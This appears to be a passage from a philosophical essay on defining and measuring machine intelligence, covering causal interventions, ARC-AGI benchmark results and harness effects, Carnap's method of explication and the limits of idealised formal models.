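### A button, a lamp and a hidden coin

Interaction affects what the system itself can find out, as well as what its examiners can. Suppose a logbook records, for each day, whether that day's visitor pressed a button and whether a lamp lit. On about half the days both happened, and on the others neither did. At least two worlds could have produced this log.

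In world A, the button turns on the lamp, and each visitor decides at random whether to press it. In world B, the button isn't connected to anything. Each morning a caretaker secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks the visitor to press the button and turns on the lamp with a separate switch. If it lands tails, he does neither.

The logs from the two worlds are identical. In both,

$$P(\text{lit} \mid \text{pressed}) = 1.$$

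Now suppose an agent ignores the caretaker and presses the button every day. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(\text{press})$ for an action that somebody imposes from outside in this way, to distinguish it from a press that merely appears in the records. The two worlds now differ:

$$P_A(\text{lit} \mid do(\text{press})) = 1, \qquad P_B(\text{lit} \mid do(\text{press})) = \tfrac12 .$$

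A passive observer who starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely will still think so after reading a million pages of the log, because each page is as probable in one world as in the other. Solomonoff's predictor might assign one world a higher probability from the start because a shorter program describes it, but the log would never change that probability.

An agent that chooses when to press can quickly tell which world it is in. If the lamp ever stays dark after a press, world A is ruled out. In world B, the coin has an even chance of landing heads on the day of any press, so the probability that the lamp lights on all of $k$ presses, as it would in world A, is $2^{-k}$. For ten presses, this is 1 in 1,024.

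The example is typical. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, for almost every causal model, knowing everything that can be observed without intervening still doesn't determine what would happen after an intervention. This belongs to a wider class of *identification problems*, which don't shrink as the sample grows. Dominitz and Manski point out that solving them requires either a different type of data or an additional assumption, and that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

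Their paper also mentions that even by interacting, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had acted differently. An agent that presses the button today and sees the lamp light can't see what the lamp would have done today without the press. It can only compare today with other days and assume that they are similar.

How people choose their actions matters more than who acts. If the visitors in world B had tossed their own coins to decide whether to press, "pressed" and "dark" would appear together on about a quarter of the days, and anybody reading the log could rule out world A. A passive observer can therefore learn about causes from other people's experiments, as students do from textbooks, though the lamp example shows that somebody has to intervene.

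A written question can test knowledge a system already has. For example, an examiner could ask, "If you press the button tomorrow, how likely is the lamp to light?" The examiner could also ask how the system would find out, and with a single button the right answer is obvious. But in an unfamiliar place with many buttons, the best next experiment depends on the result of the last one. The examiner would have to supply each result before asking for the next step, which would make the test interactive.

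### What a successful agent must know

Some recent theorems show that an agent that performs well enough must have certain knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that has to keep making good decisions when somebody changes the process that generates its data, for example by disconnecting the caretaker's switch. They prove that if the agent's performance stays close to optimal under a large enough range of changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that process. If its performance is always optimal, the model is exact. The theorem covers decisions that don't change the facts they depend on, such as a doctor's diagnosis, so even this kind of success doesn't require interaction in the strict sense.

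*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for tasks with many steps. The agent receives goals such as reaching one state and then another, in an environment with finitely many states that it can fully observe. If it achieves a wide enough range of goals nearly as reliably as the best possible agent, anyone who knows its policy can work out roughly how likely each action is to lead to each state. The estimates get better as the agent fails less often and handles longer goals. If an agent can only handle goals one step away, its policy may not be enough to estimate these probabilities.

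In the proof, this information comes from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose an agent in world B will press the button ten times, and must say beforehand whether the lamp will light more than four times or at most four times. A capable agent chooses "more than four", which has a probability of about 62 per cent. If the dividing line moves up to five, it chooses "at most five", which also has a probability of about 62 per cent. This change in its answer shows that its policy treats the chance of a light as about a half. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

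These theorems support the defenders of fixed questions in one respect. An agent that succeeds widely must have a model of its environment, and the examiner can recover that model by asking what the agent would do in hypothetical situations. But the theorems don't cover how the agent got the model. A system that learned only from the logbook can't have learned whether the button works, and questions about past days wouldn't reveal this gap. The examiner would have to think to ask about an intervention, whereas an agent in an interactive test intervenes whenever it acts.

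### A simple program that kept up with people

An interactive test can still measure intelligence poorly. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave the same interactive test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps updating its estimates of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The test was a simplified version of the one Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed in 2010.

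Each participant moved around a small network of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through the same cells in repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards behind it and Evil left negative ones. The participant could see both characters but had to work out which was which. The seven exercises lasted from 20 to 80 steps each, 350 in total. The score was the average reward per step, between −1 and 1. Random moves would score 0 on average.

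The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($P = 0.506$). The published statistics make it unlikely that people had an advantage of more than about 0.05, but with only 20 people they don't prove that the two were equal. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test probably wasn't general enough.

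Some details of the experiment favoured the program. Before the test, the experimenters tried 400 combinations of its two settings, with 1,000 practice sessions for each, and chose a combination that worked well. Good and Evil also never reacted to the participant. However, people could carry lessons over from one exercise to the next, while the program started afresh each time.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the main problem was the choice of environments. Like the universal intelligence measure, their test favoured simple environments, and they argue that this leaves no room for rich interaction. They would give more weight to environments that react to the agent, involve other agents, or let it build on what it has already learned. Complexity did predict difficulty to some extent, since both people and the program earned less when the patterns were more complex (correlations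 of −0.26 and −0.44, respectively).

As with the undergraduate's program and the C-test, a simple program matched people on a test that should have separated them, even though this test was interactive. The result doesn't refute the universal intelligence measure, which covers far more environments than these seven.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019 François Chollet proposed a definition that puts the way a system learns at the centre. He defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise. The full formula averages over tasks and over possible courses of training, with weights for each. The main part is the ratio

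$$\frac{GD}{P + E} .$$

$GD$ is the generalisation difficulty, roughly the share of a good solution that training didn't supply. $P$ is the amount of relevant knowledge built into the system at the start, and $E$ is the amount of relevant information it received in training.

Suppose two warehouse programs reach the same skill in a new building. The task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and each program starts with relevant knowledge of 0.2. If the first program needed experience of 0.1, its ratio of difficulty to knowledge plus experience is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2. If the second needed 0.4, its ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1. Both programs would get the same score on a test of final skill, but on Chollet's definition the first is twice as intelligent at this task.

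In the definition, the system receives feedback during training. Its current program responds to a situation from the task, and the system can use the feedback on that response to write a better program. Useful feedback also adds to $E$, so a system that needs a great deal of correction gets less credit for the skill it acquires.

Chollet's definition doesn't require interaction, because a task's training can consist entirely of worked examples. But if every system receives the same examples, the test can't show which systems would have needed fewer. When the learner's responses affect what comes next, a system that chooses informative actions can reach the same skill with less experience. In the lamp example, an agent that tries the button at once needs only a few days, while one that keeps reading the log never finds out.

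### From puzzles to games

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of fixed puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set in the same format. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs these tests, says in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence".

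ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with simple turn-based games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019, and lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the new demands.

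*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two reasons for moving from fixed puzzles to interactive games. The first is that even carefully built sets of puzzles can become unreliable as tests once developers train their models on similar material. The second is that games test more directly whether a system can adapt to "unknown unknowns". Only the second reason supports interaction itself, since developers can train models on similar games too and the first problem therefore calls only for new questions.

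The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the baseline. A perfect score requires completing the games without taking many more actions than that. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

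According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the fixed questions of ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026 and 30.16 per cent on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, the highest ARC-AGI-3 score at the time. One caveat to this comparison is that an average person might score closer to 50 than to 100 on the games.

### How much of the score comes from the harness

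A language model can't play a game by itself. A *harness*, the software around the model, sends it a description of each new position and passes its chosen action back to the game. The harness also determines how much the model can remember, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed how much this can affect scores.

When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, its harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that its official scores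 leave out settings specific to one provider to make the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The *Standard* harness is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The *Provider Adapter* harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent with Standard and 99.9 per cent with Provider Adapter.

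Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. At "none", it scored 35.2 and 96.7 per cent. So Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and the least reasoning than with the Standard harness and the most reasoning.

In Legg and Hutter's formal model, a policy can use the whole history. A model whose harness discards part of the history can only follow policies that depend on what remains, however capable it is. How to interpret the test therefore depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the model alone, the Standard harness is part of the environment, and the test measures how well the model performs without the full history. If the agent is the model together with its memory, changing the harness changes the agent.

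*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software project Strands Agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the project's own harness, compared with its official 30.16 per cent. If the two figures refer to comparable games, most of Opus 5's shortfall in July came from the setup around the model. The developers reported the score themselves, however, and a harness can add abilities as well as preserve memories. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra built separate tools for each game. In the maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

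### A different ability or a harder test

A high score on the fixed puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and a low score on the games of ARC-AGI-3 don't by themselves show that interaction requires a different ability, because the games may just be harder. The same student can get 97 per cent in an easy algebra exam and 30 per cent in a hard one. Stronger evidence would be one system doing better than another on the puzzles but worse on the games. If the games were only harder puzzles, the system that did better on the puzzles should usually do better on the games too.

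ARC Prize's *Results* contains several reversals. The table below gives some of its percentage scores for models listed between July and November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5 | 89.2 | 35.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2 | 61.4 | 10.05 |
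| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |

Inkling 2 Small beats Grok 4.7 by 20 points on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but Grok scores about four times as high on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 on both sets of puzzles but scores less than half as high on the games. Sonnet and Inkling have almost the same puzzle scores but are 70 points apart on the games. A model's puzzle scores are evidently a poor predictor of its game scores.

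This evidence is weaker than it looks because the list doesn't give the harness for each score, and its figure of 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 shows that some of its results aren't Standard. Part of a 70-point difference could therefore come from differences in memory. A short puzzle hardly tests the ability to manage memory over hundreds of moves, so these results could still reveal a separate ability. But an examiner could also test that ability with fixed questions about a very long document.

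To isolate exploration, one could give a model a complete record of another player's moves and ask it what to do next. If the model does well with the record but badly on its own, it can use evidence but is bad at gathering it. If it does badly both times, the problem is in its inference, planning or memory, which written questions could also have revealed.

Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* describes something close to the first half of this experiment. An agent using GPT-5.6 played the public games and wrote manuals for them. An agent using Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then read the manuals and scored 96.42. Agno develops software for such agents and reported the result itself. ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Gemini 3.7 Flash without the manuals for comparison. Even so, the result suggests that once a game has been explored, an agent can rely largely on written information to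 play it, though writing the manuals still required that exploration.

In March 2026, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) took leading models' poor performance on interactive tests as a sign of fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration. But six months later, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. By November, it listed scores of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2.

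High scores on the games also don't establish how intelligent these models are by Chollet's definition. Counting actions measures the experience a model needs inside a game, which is part of $E$. It doesn't measure $P$, the relevant knowledge the model has before the game starts, and a model trained on a vast amount of text and practice may have a lot. ARC Prize designs the games to require only basic concepts that people already have, but this doesn't measure the model's prior knowledge. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

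The games also demand less exploration than the real world. ARC Prize acknowledges that they have deterministic rules and fixed goals. Pressing a button in the same state always has the same result, so a player never has to repeat an action to rule out chance. If a warehouse program tries a new route and the orders leave on time, the reason may be that the day was quiet, so the program has to decide how many more trials are worthwhile. A model could score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 without having to make that decision.

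## When a stipulated definition departs from the ordinary meaning

Suppose somebody defined intelligence as a system's score on ARC-AGI-3. Any model that scored 100 per cent would then be as intelligent as anything can be, but calling it that would only restate its score. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) mention the common complaint that such definitions are circular, because the only way to check whether the tests measure intelligence is to use more tests.

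Legg and Hutter's formula and Alexander's ordinals are exact and far more elaborate than this, but exactness does not guarantee that a definition is about intelligence.

### Reports, stipulations and explications

A dictionary definition reports how people use a word, so it can be false. Someone who stipulates a definition only announces how they will use the word, so they can't be mistaken in the same way, though they may mislead readers who forget the announcement. Mahoney, for example, stipulates that self-improvement can't use outside information.

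Carnap's method of explication is more ambitious. The theorist replaces an ordinary concept with a more exact one that can serve its purposes. Brun (2015) describes this as re-engineering a concept rather than as a kind of definition. According to Chen, Carnap held that it "makes no good sense" to ask whether the replacement is right or wrong, and that we can ask only how satisfactory it is compared with its rivals.

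Carnap compared proposed replacements for an ordinary concept by four criteria, each a matter of degree, and illustrated them with the change from "warmer" to "temperature". The new concept should be *similar* to the old one, and the thing that feels warmer usually does have the higher temperature. It should be *exact*, as temperature is once we have rules for using thermometers. It should be *fruitful*, meaning that it helps to state general laws, such as the law relating the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas. It should also be as *simple* as the other criteria allow.

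Theorists may give up some similarity to a word's ordinary meaning if the definition gains enough in other respects. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept of fish was more useful in biology. But a definition can depart too far from the ordinary meaning. Chen points out that defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but hardly anybody would accept it.

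Carnap also recommended examining the ordinary concept before replacing it. Scholars of his day were defending rival definitions of probability, and he concluded that many of them were talking about different things. "This coin has a probability of one half of landing heads" can be about how often it lands heads in the long run, while "there was probably once water on Mars" is about how well the evidence supports a claim. Carnap argued that no broader concept covers both.

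Similarly, Legg and Hutter may be explicating the intelligence people show in getting things done, and Alexander the intelligence of someone who understands a great deal. In that case, the warehouse program and the theorem-printer needn't be measured on the same scale, and neither measure refutes the other. A disagreement would remain only if one side claimed to have captured everything people mean by the word.

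### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that to replace an ordinary concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject", which leaves a philosophical problem about the ordinary concept unsolved. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, explains the objection with an example about warmth. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only Jessica or only Luke is wrong, so the plate seems to be neither. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because we can measure the plate with a thermometer. But we still don't know what was wrong with the original argument or why it seemed convincing.

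Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, while an exact language is like a microtome, an instrument that cuts very thin slices for a microscope. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher, who also defends explication, answers that this is because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife.

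Carnap had a better reply. The *Methodology* supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him reports his view that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary language is vague, and that a more exact language can expose the confusion. If a problem disappears when stated exactly, it may not have been genuine.

Whether replacing "intelligence" with an exact substitute changes the subject depends on what someone wanted to know. For an engineer who needs a program to run a warehouse, an estimate of expected reward may be more useful than the word "intelligent". Someone who asks whether the theorem-printer is intelligent is asking about the ordinary meaning of the word. Alexander can give the machine a score, but the score doesn't explain why some people hesitate to call it intelligent.

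Maher also describes how an exact result can help answer an ordinary question. Trying to state the question exactly often shows that it was ambiguous. If the exact concept matches the ordinary one in most known cases, we have some reason to expect a match in a new case. We can also translate the proof back into ordinary words and see whether it still seems sound. Pinder adds that all this requires keeping both concepts in use and comparing them, so the exact concept hasn't fully replaced the ordinary one.

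### How Wang applies the criteria

Wang uses Carnap's criteria to compare five kinds of definition of AI. He describes a human $H$ and a computer $C$ by the percepts $P$ they receive, the internal states $S$ they go through and the actions $A$ they take. The definitions differ in which of these must be similar in $H$ and $C$.

Someone who wants to copy the brain requires all three to be similar. Wang finds this too narrow to match the ordinary concept, because we can talk sensibly about intelligence in animals and extraterrestrials. He compares it to confusing the goal of flying with the goal of flying like a bird. The Turing test drops the internal states but still requires human-like conversation, which an intelligent extraterrestrial might not manage. (Turing himself offered his test only as a sufficient condition.)

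Other researchers define AI as the ability to solve problems that only human minds can solve. A problem stops qualifying once a program solves it, so the definition has no stable boundary. Textbooks often divide intelligence into functions such as learning, planning and perception. This approach has been fruitful, but functions developed separately may not fit together.

Wang's own definition belongs to a fifth kind, which looks for a general principle connecting a system's whole experience with its whole behaviour:

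$$A_C = F_C(P_C), \qquad A_H = F_H(P_H), \qquad F_C \approx F_H .$$

The computer may have different experiences from the human and act differently, as long as the rule $F$ that leads from experience to action is similar. Hutter's work is another example.

Wang acknowledges that the criteria conflict and that researchers weigh them subjectively. Chen applied the same four criteria and preferred his own definition. The criteria make such disagreements easier to discuss but don't settle them. In his comparison, Wang also assumes that an intelligent system perceives and acts. A closed system has no percepts after it starts, so Wang has assumed an answer to the question of interaction before anyone applies the criteria.

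### Four cases

We can test a definition for similarity on cases that nearly everyone judges alike.

A paralysed mathematician can't move or speak, but her mind is as good as ever, and an illness that affected only her muscles wouldn't make her less intelligent. Definitions based on knowledge or prediction fit this judgement, and so does Wang's, since she can still revise her beliefs. Legg and Hutter's definition seems not to fit, because she can't achieve much. Its defenders can reply that her body is part of the environment, and that the agent is whatever sends instructions to it. In this environment the instructions have no effect, so no other agent would do better, and her score depends on how she would do in all other environments.

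This reply requires a boundary between the agent and its body, and theorists of embedded agents reject that boundary. On Orseau and Ring's measure, changes to an agent's physical parts directly affect its score, so paralysis could lower the score. Their measure may be a better guide to what will happen to a robot, but it is further from the ordinary concept of intelligence.

Some popular tests depart even further from the ordinary meaning of intelligence. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that the mathematician would fail, in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee.

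A ten-year-old who doesn't care about pattern puzzles solves a page of them correctly because her teacher assigned it. Legg and Hutter's formula gives her full marks because it counts the reward her answers earn, whether or not she wants it. If she draws horses instead the next day, her reward falls to zero, but nobody would conclude that she had become less intelligent.

An examiner could offer the child something she likes. The formula cannot represent this, because each environment fixes its own rewards, which are the same for every agent. The computer scientist John McCarthy's definition handles the case better. He called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and the child has that ability on both days.

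McCarthy's definition raises the question of what it means to have a goal. Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*, summarise an answer that Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave in 2016. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Sutton holds that having a goal depends on an observer as well as on the system. On this view, a system seeks a goal if it is more useful to understand it by its outcomes than by its mechanisms. A resident does best to think of a thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while the technician who repairs it does better to think about its parts.

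Sutton's account makes it easy to apply McCarthy's definition to machines. But if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and goals depend on an observer, then intelligence may depend on one too. An observer who could follow every step of a chess program's calculation might have no use for the idea that it was trying to win, yet the program would play just as well, and most people would call it just as intelligent. Sutton could reply that what matters is usefulness to observers like us. Legg and Hutter avoid this dependence on an observer because the environment supplies the goal, and Alexander avoids it because his agents don't need goals.

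Ned Block's machine finds every reply in a giant lookup table, and most people agree with him that it isn't intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that it is intelligent, as they must if only the policy counts. The textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (artint.info) takes the same view when it treats agents with the same effect in the world as equally good.

Other definitions exclude the lookup table. Wang wouldn't call it intelligent because it doesn't adapt. Chollet would treat its answers as prior knowledge and give it little credit for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in its own *What is Intelligence?*, suggests dividing an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses. If the agent makes one of two possible observations per turn, a table for 270 turns needs about $4 \times 10^{81}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable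 universe. Its score would therefore be practically zero.

Dividing achievement by resources used also causes problems. A thermostat achieves very little but uses so few resources that it might get a higher ratio than a person. MIRI's ratio would also rank the clever rat in Legg and Hutter's example above an equally able human.

Two people are locked in a room. One works out where the key is, and the other breaks down the door. Both reach their goal, but being strong enough to break down a door doesn't make someone intelligent. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* makes the same point about money. Someone who receives ten billion dollars can achieve far more goals in far more environments, but hasn't become more intelligent.

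Legg and Hutter's informal definition seems to wrongly count muscles and money as part of intelligence. Their formula excludes both if they belong to the environment, because every agent then faces the same environments with the same muscles and money. McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" also excludes them.

None of this excludes brute-force search. Wang observes that people don't usually call it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility, even when the method works perfectly. AIXI does almost exactly that, since it considers every computable environment and every possible future. So AIXI, which gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure, succeeds by a method that many people regard as a substitute for intelligence. The same objection applies to Solomonoff's predictor, which runs every program. However, ordinary judgement is less firm about brute-force search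 than about muscles, since many people who knew that Deep Blue searched through millions of positions still called it intelligent.

### "Merely a name"

Alexander tells anyone who thinks his ordinals have nothing to do with intelligence that the word "is merely a name we have chosen" and that he could choose another without affecting his structural results.

We can check this by calling an agent's score on his measure its "ordinal height". By his theorem, a truthful agent that knows its product's code, and knows that the product is truthful, has a greater ordinal height than the product. The proof is unchanged, so the defence succeeds for the theorem itself.

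He opens his paper by asking whether an AGI can create a more intelligent AGI, and answers "Not without outside help". He adds that the answer holds under idealised assumptions and for "a certain theoretical type of intelligence". These qualifications keep the statement true, but once his definition replaces the ordinary meaning of "intelligent", the question is whether an AGI can create another of greater ordinal height. Few readers would have wondered about that, because the original question is interesting mostly for the ordinary meaning of the word.

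The defence fails when he draws practical conclusions, such as his speculation that creating only one AGI could reduce the danger of losing control. In the new vocabulary, the theorem shows only that this AGI's descendants would have ever smaller ordinal heights, which needn't make them less dangerous.

The word "knowledge" can be ambiguous in the same way. Alexander concludes that without outside help the descendants' "knowledge must degenerate". This is fair if an agent counts as knowing everything it would eventually deduce. In ordinary speech, though, a machine that finds a proof within an hour knows more than an ancestor that would need a million years to find it, even if the ancestor would eventually prove more theorems.

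Alexander relies partly on the freedom to define a term as he chooses, but he also argues that naming large ordinals takes creativity and an ability to generalise. That could link ordinal height to practical ability. But it is an argument that his measure resembles the ordinary meaning of intelligence, so the measure becomes an explication and has to pass the same tests as the others.

The definition seems to satisfy Maher's steps only in part. Stating the question exactly did reveal that "create a more intelligent machine" leaves open whether the creator understands and trusts what it made. But the definition matches known cases poorly, since a simple program with a notation from a logic textbook can outrank a brilliant mathematician. In ordinary words, the proof is something like "A teacher who knows everything her student will ever conclude, and knows that he is always right, can draw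 a conclusion that he never will." That sounds plausible as a claim about knowledge, but it doesn't follow that she is better at anything else.

Legg and Hutter write that a definition "must encompass the essence of human intelligence", which commits them to a definition close to the ordinary meaning. They therefore can't defend "intelligence" as just a name for their score, and they don't try to. If we call the score "weighted reward" instead, AIXI still ranks first by definition. But it is the most intelligent agent possible only if intelligence consists in weighted reward, and the lookup table is a reason to doubt that.

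Their measure also settles by definition whether intelligence helps people get what they want. In the ordinary sense of the word, intelligence usually seems to help, but a negotiator might do worse because everyone knows how clever she is and nobody trusts her. One would have to study people to find out how often this happens. If intelligence is success averaged over environments, though, more intelligent agents necessarily succeed more on average, and no study is needed. Strawson could fairly object that this definition changes the subject.

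Wang gives another example of a conclusion that depends on the definition. He thinks that if intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, it may be inevitable that machines will become more intelligent than humans, since the set keeps growing for machines but not for us. If intelligence is instead a set of principles that we must understand before we can build them into a machine, he thinks there can be no superintelligence beyond our comprehension. Both conclusions are about the same future machines, and someone worried about those machines should ask what they will be able to do.

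### Whether one ranking is possible

All the measures so far assume that any two systems can be ranked by intelligence, even if they tie. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject this assumption. They define intelligence as "the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information", which is close to Legg and Hutter's wording. But they argue that any single score would be arbitrary, because there are so many kinds of goal and environment and no authoritative way to list or weigh them. One model might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, and an equally plausible model would give a very different number.

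They suggest that human intelligence looks general to us partly because we judge it on tasks we favour. Nearly all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea or in the middle of the sky. They call AI a *strange* intelligence because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle doesn't by itself show that an image classifier lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it.

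One could keep part of the ranking by placing one system above another only if it does at least as well on everything and better on something. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that some pairs of systems may be comparable and others not. On the three ARC tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks above Grok 4.7 under any weighting, but whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks above Gemini 3.8 Flash depends on the weights.

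This compromise works for short lists of tasks, but not for all computable environments, where no policy dominates another. Legg and Hutter therefore need their weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that other weights would be about as defensible. Still, a ranking can be useful without being the only reasonable one, as long as its users remember which weights produced it. Alexander can also accept much of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument, since he allows that intelligence may be "inherently multi-dimensional" and claims to measure one aspect of it.

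Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related objection to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They regard intelligence as a *thick* concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which gives other kinds of work less weight. The technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and his co-author propose a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. Even researchers who say they only want a common vocabulary make value judgments, for example by leaving out physical tasks without explanation.

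Someone has to decide what a definition should cover, and Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness already depends on people's purposes. But once people have chosen to include coffee-making, whether the robot made the coffee is a matter of fact. The objection is strongest when a company chooses a definition that suits its business and then presents the result as a discovery about intelligence in general.

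### Whether a working definition is enough

MIRI argues that researchers can begin serious discussion of artificial general intelligence with a rough definition and make it more exact along the way. MIRI's example is the self-driving car, on which engineers made progress even though nobody ever settled what counts as one. Candidates included cars that followed a buried cable and a 1995 vehicle that drove itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States.

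This is sensible advice for people who build systems or plan for their effects. As MIRI notes, the engineers had exact measures, such as accident rates and how long a car could run unassisted, and they could improve these without agreeing on a name for the result. But nobody was trying to prove from the meaning of "self-driving" that such a car could or couldn't exist. Someone who argues that a machine can't design a more intelligent one relies on the meaning of "intelligent", and a rough definition may leave it unclear whether the conclusion follows.

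## What a formal model must satisfy to bear on real AI systems

An exact definition can settle whether a conclusion follows, but only for the idealised machines it describes. Alexander's agents know every logical consequence of what they know and are never wrong, unlike any machine yet built. He defends this kind of idealisation by citing the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who likens an idealised AGI to "the frictionless plane in physics". Goertzel hopes that people can apply what they learn from the simplified case to more realistic ones.

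### When an idealisation is harmless

Physicists can calculate how much the missing friction matters. A block sliding down a slope of angle $\theta$ accelerates at

$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of a falling object and $\mu$ measures the friction. On a frictionless plane, $\mu$ is 0. If the slope is 30 degrees and $\mu$ is really 0.01, ignoring friction makes the answer about 2 per cent too high. If $\mu$ is 0.02, the answer is about 4 per cent too high. A small departure from the ideal causes a small error, so the idealisation is harmless here.

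Now suppose someone wants to know whether a parked car will stay on a hill. On a frictionless hill, every car slides to the bottom. On a real hill with a slope of 10 degrees, the car stays put if the coefficient of friction $\mu$ is above about 0.18, and ordinary tyres on a dry road have a much higher coefficient. Whether an idealisation is harmless therefore depends on the conclusion drawn from it. That conclusion must change little as we relax the assumption as far as real systems require.

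An idealisation can also be harmless because it errs in a known direction. A Turing machine's endless tape does no harm in a proof that a task is impossible, since a real computer can do nothing that a Turing machine can't. The tape is more of a problem in a proof that a task is possible, because a real machine may run out of memory.

### Five checks

A definition should exclude programs that plainly lack the property in question. Mahoney's definition of recursive self-improvement doesn't, since a program that prints ever larger numbers satisfies it. Under this definition, a theorem that self-improving programs exist would be true, but only because of trivial programs like this one.

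A theorem and the conclusion drawn from it should be about the same quantity. Suppose someone proves that a warehouse program always picks the shortest route and concludes that orders will leave on time. The theorem is about distance, but the conclusion is about time, and the shortest route may be slow because it goes through the most crowded aisle. The argument needs evidence that shorter routes take less time.

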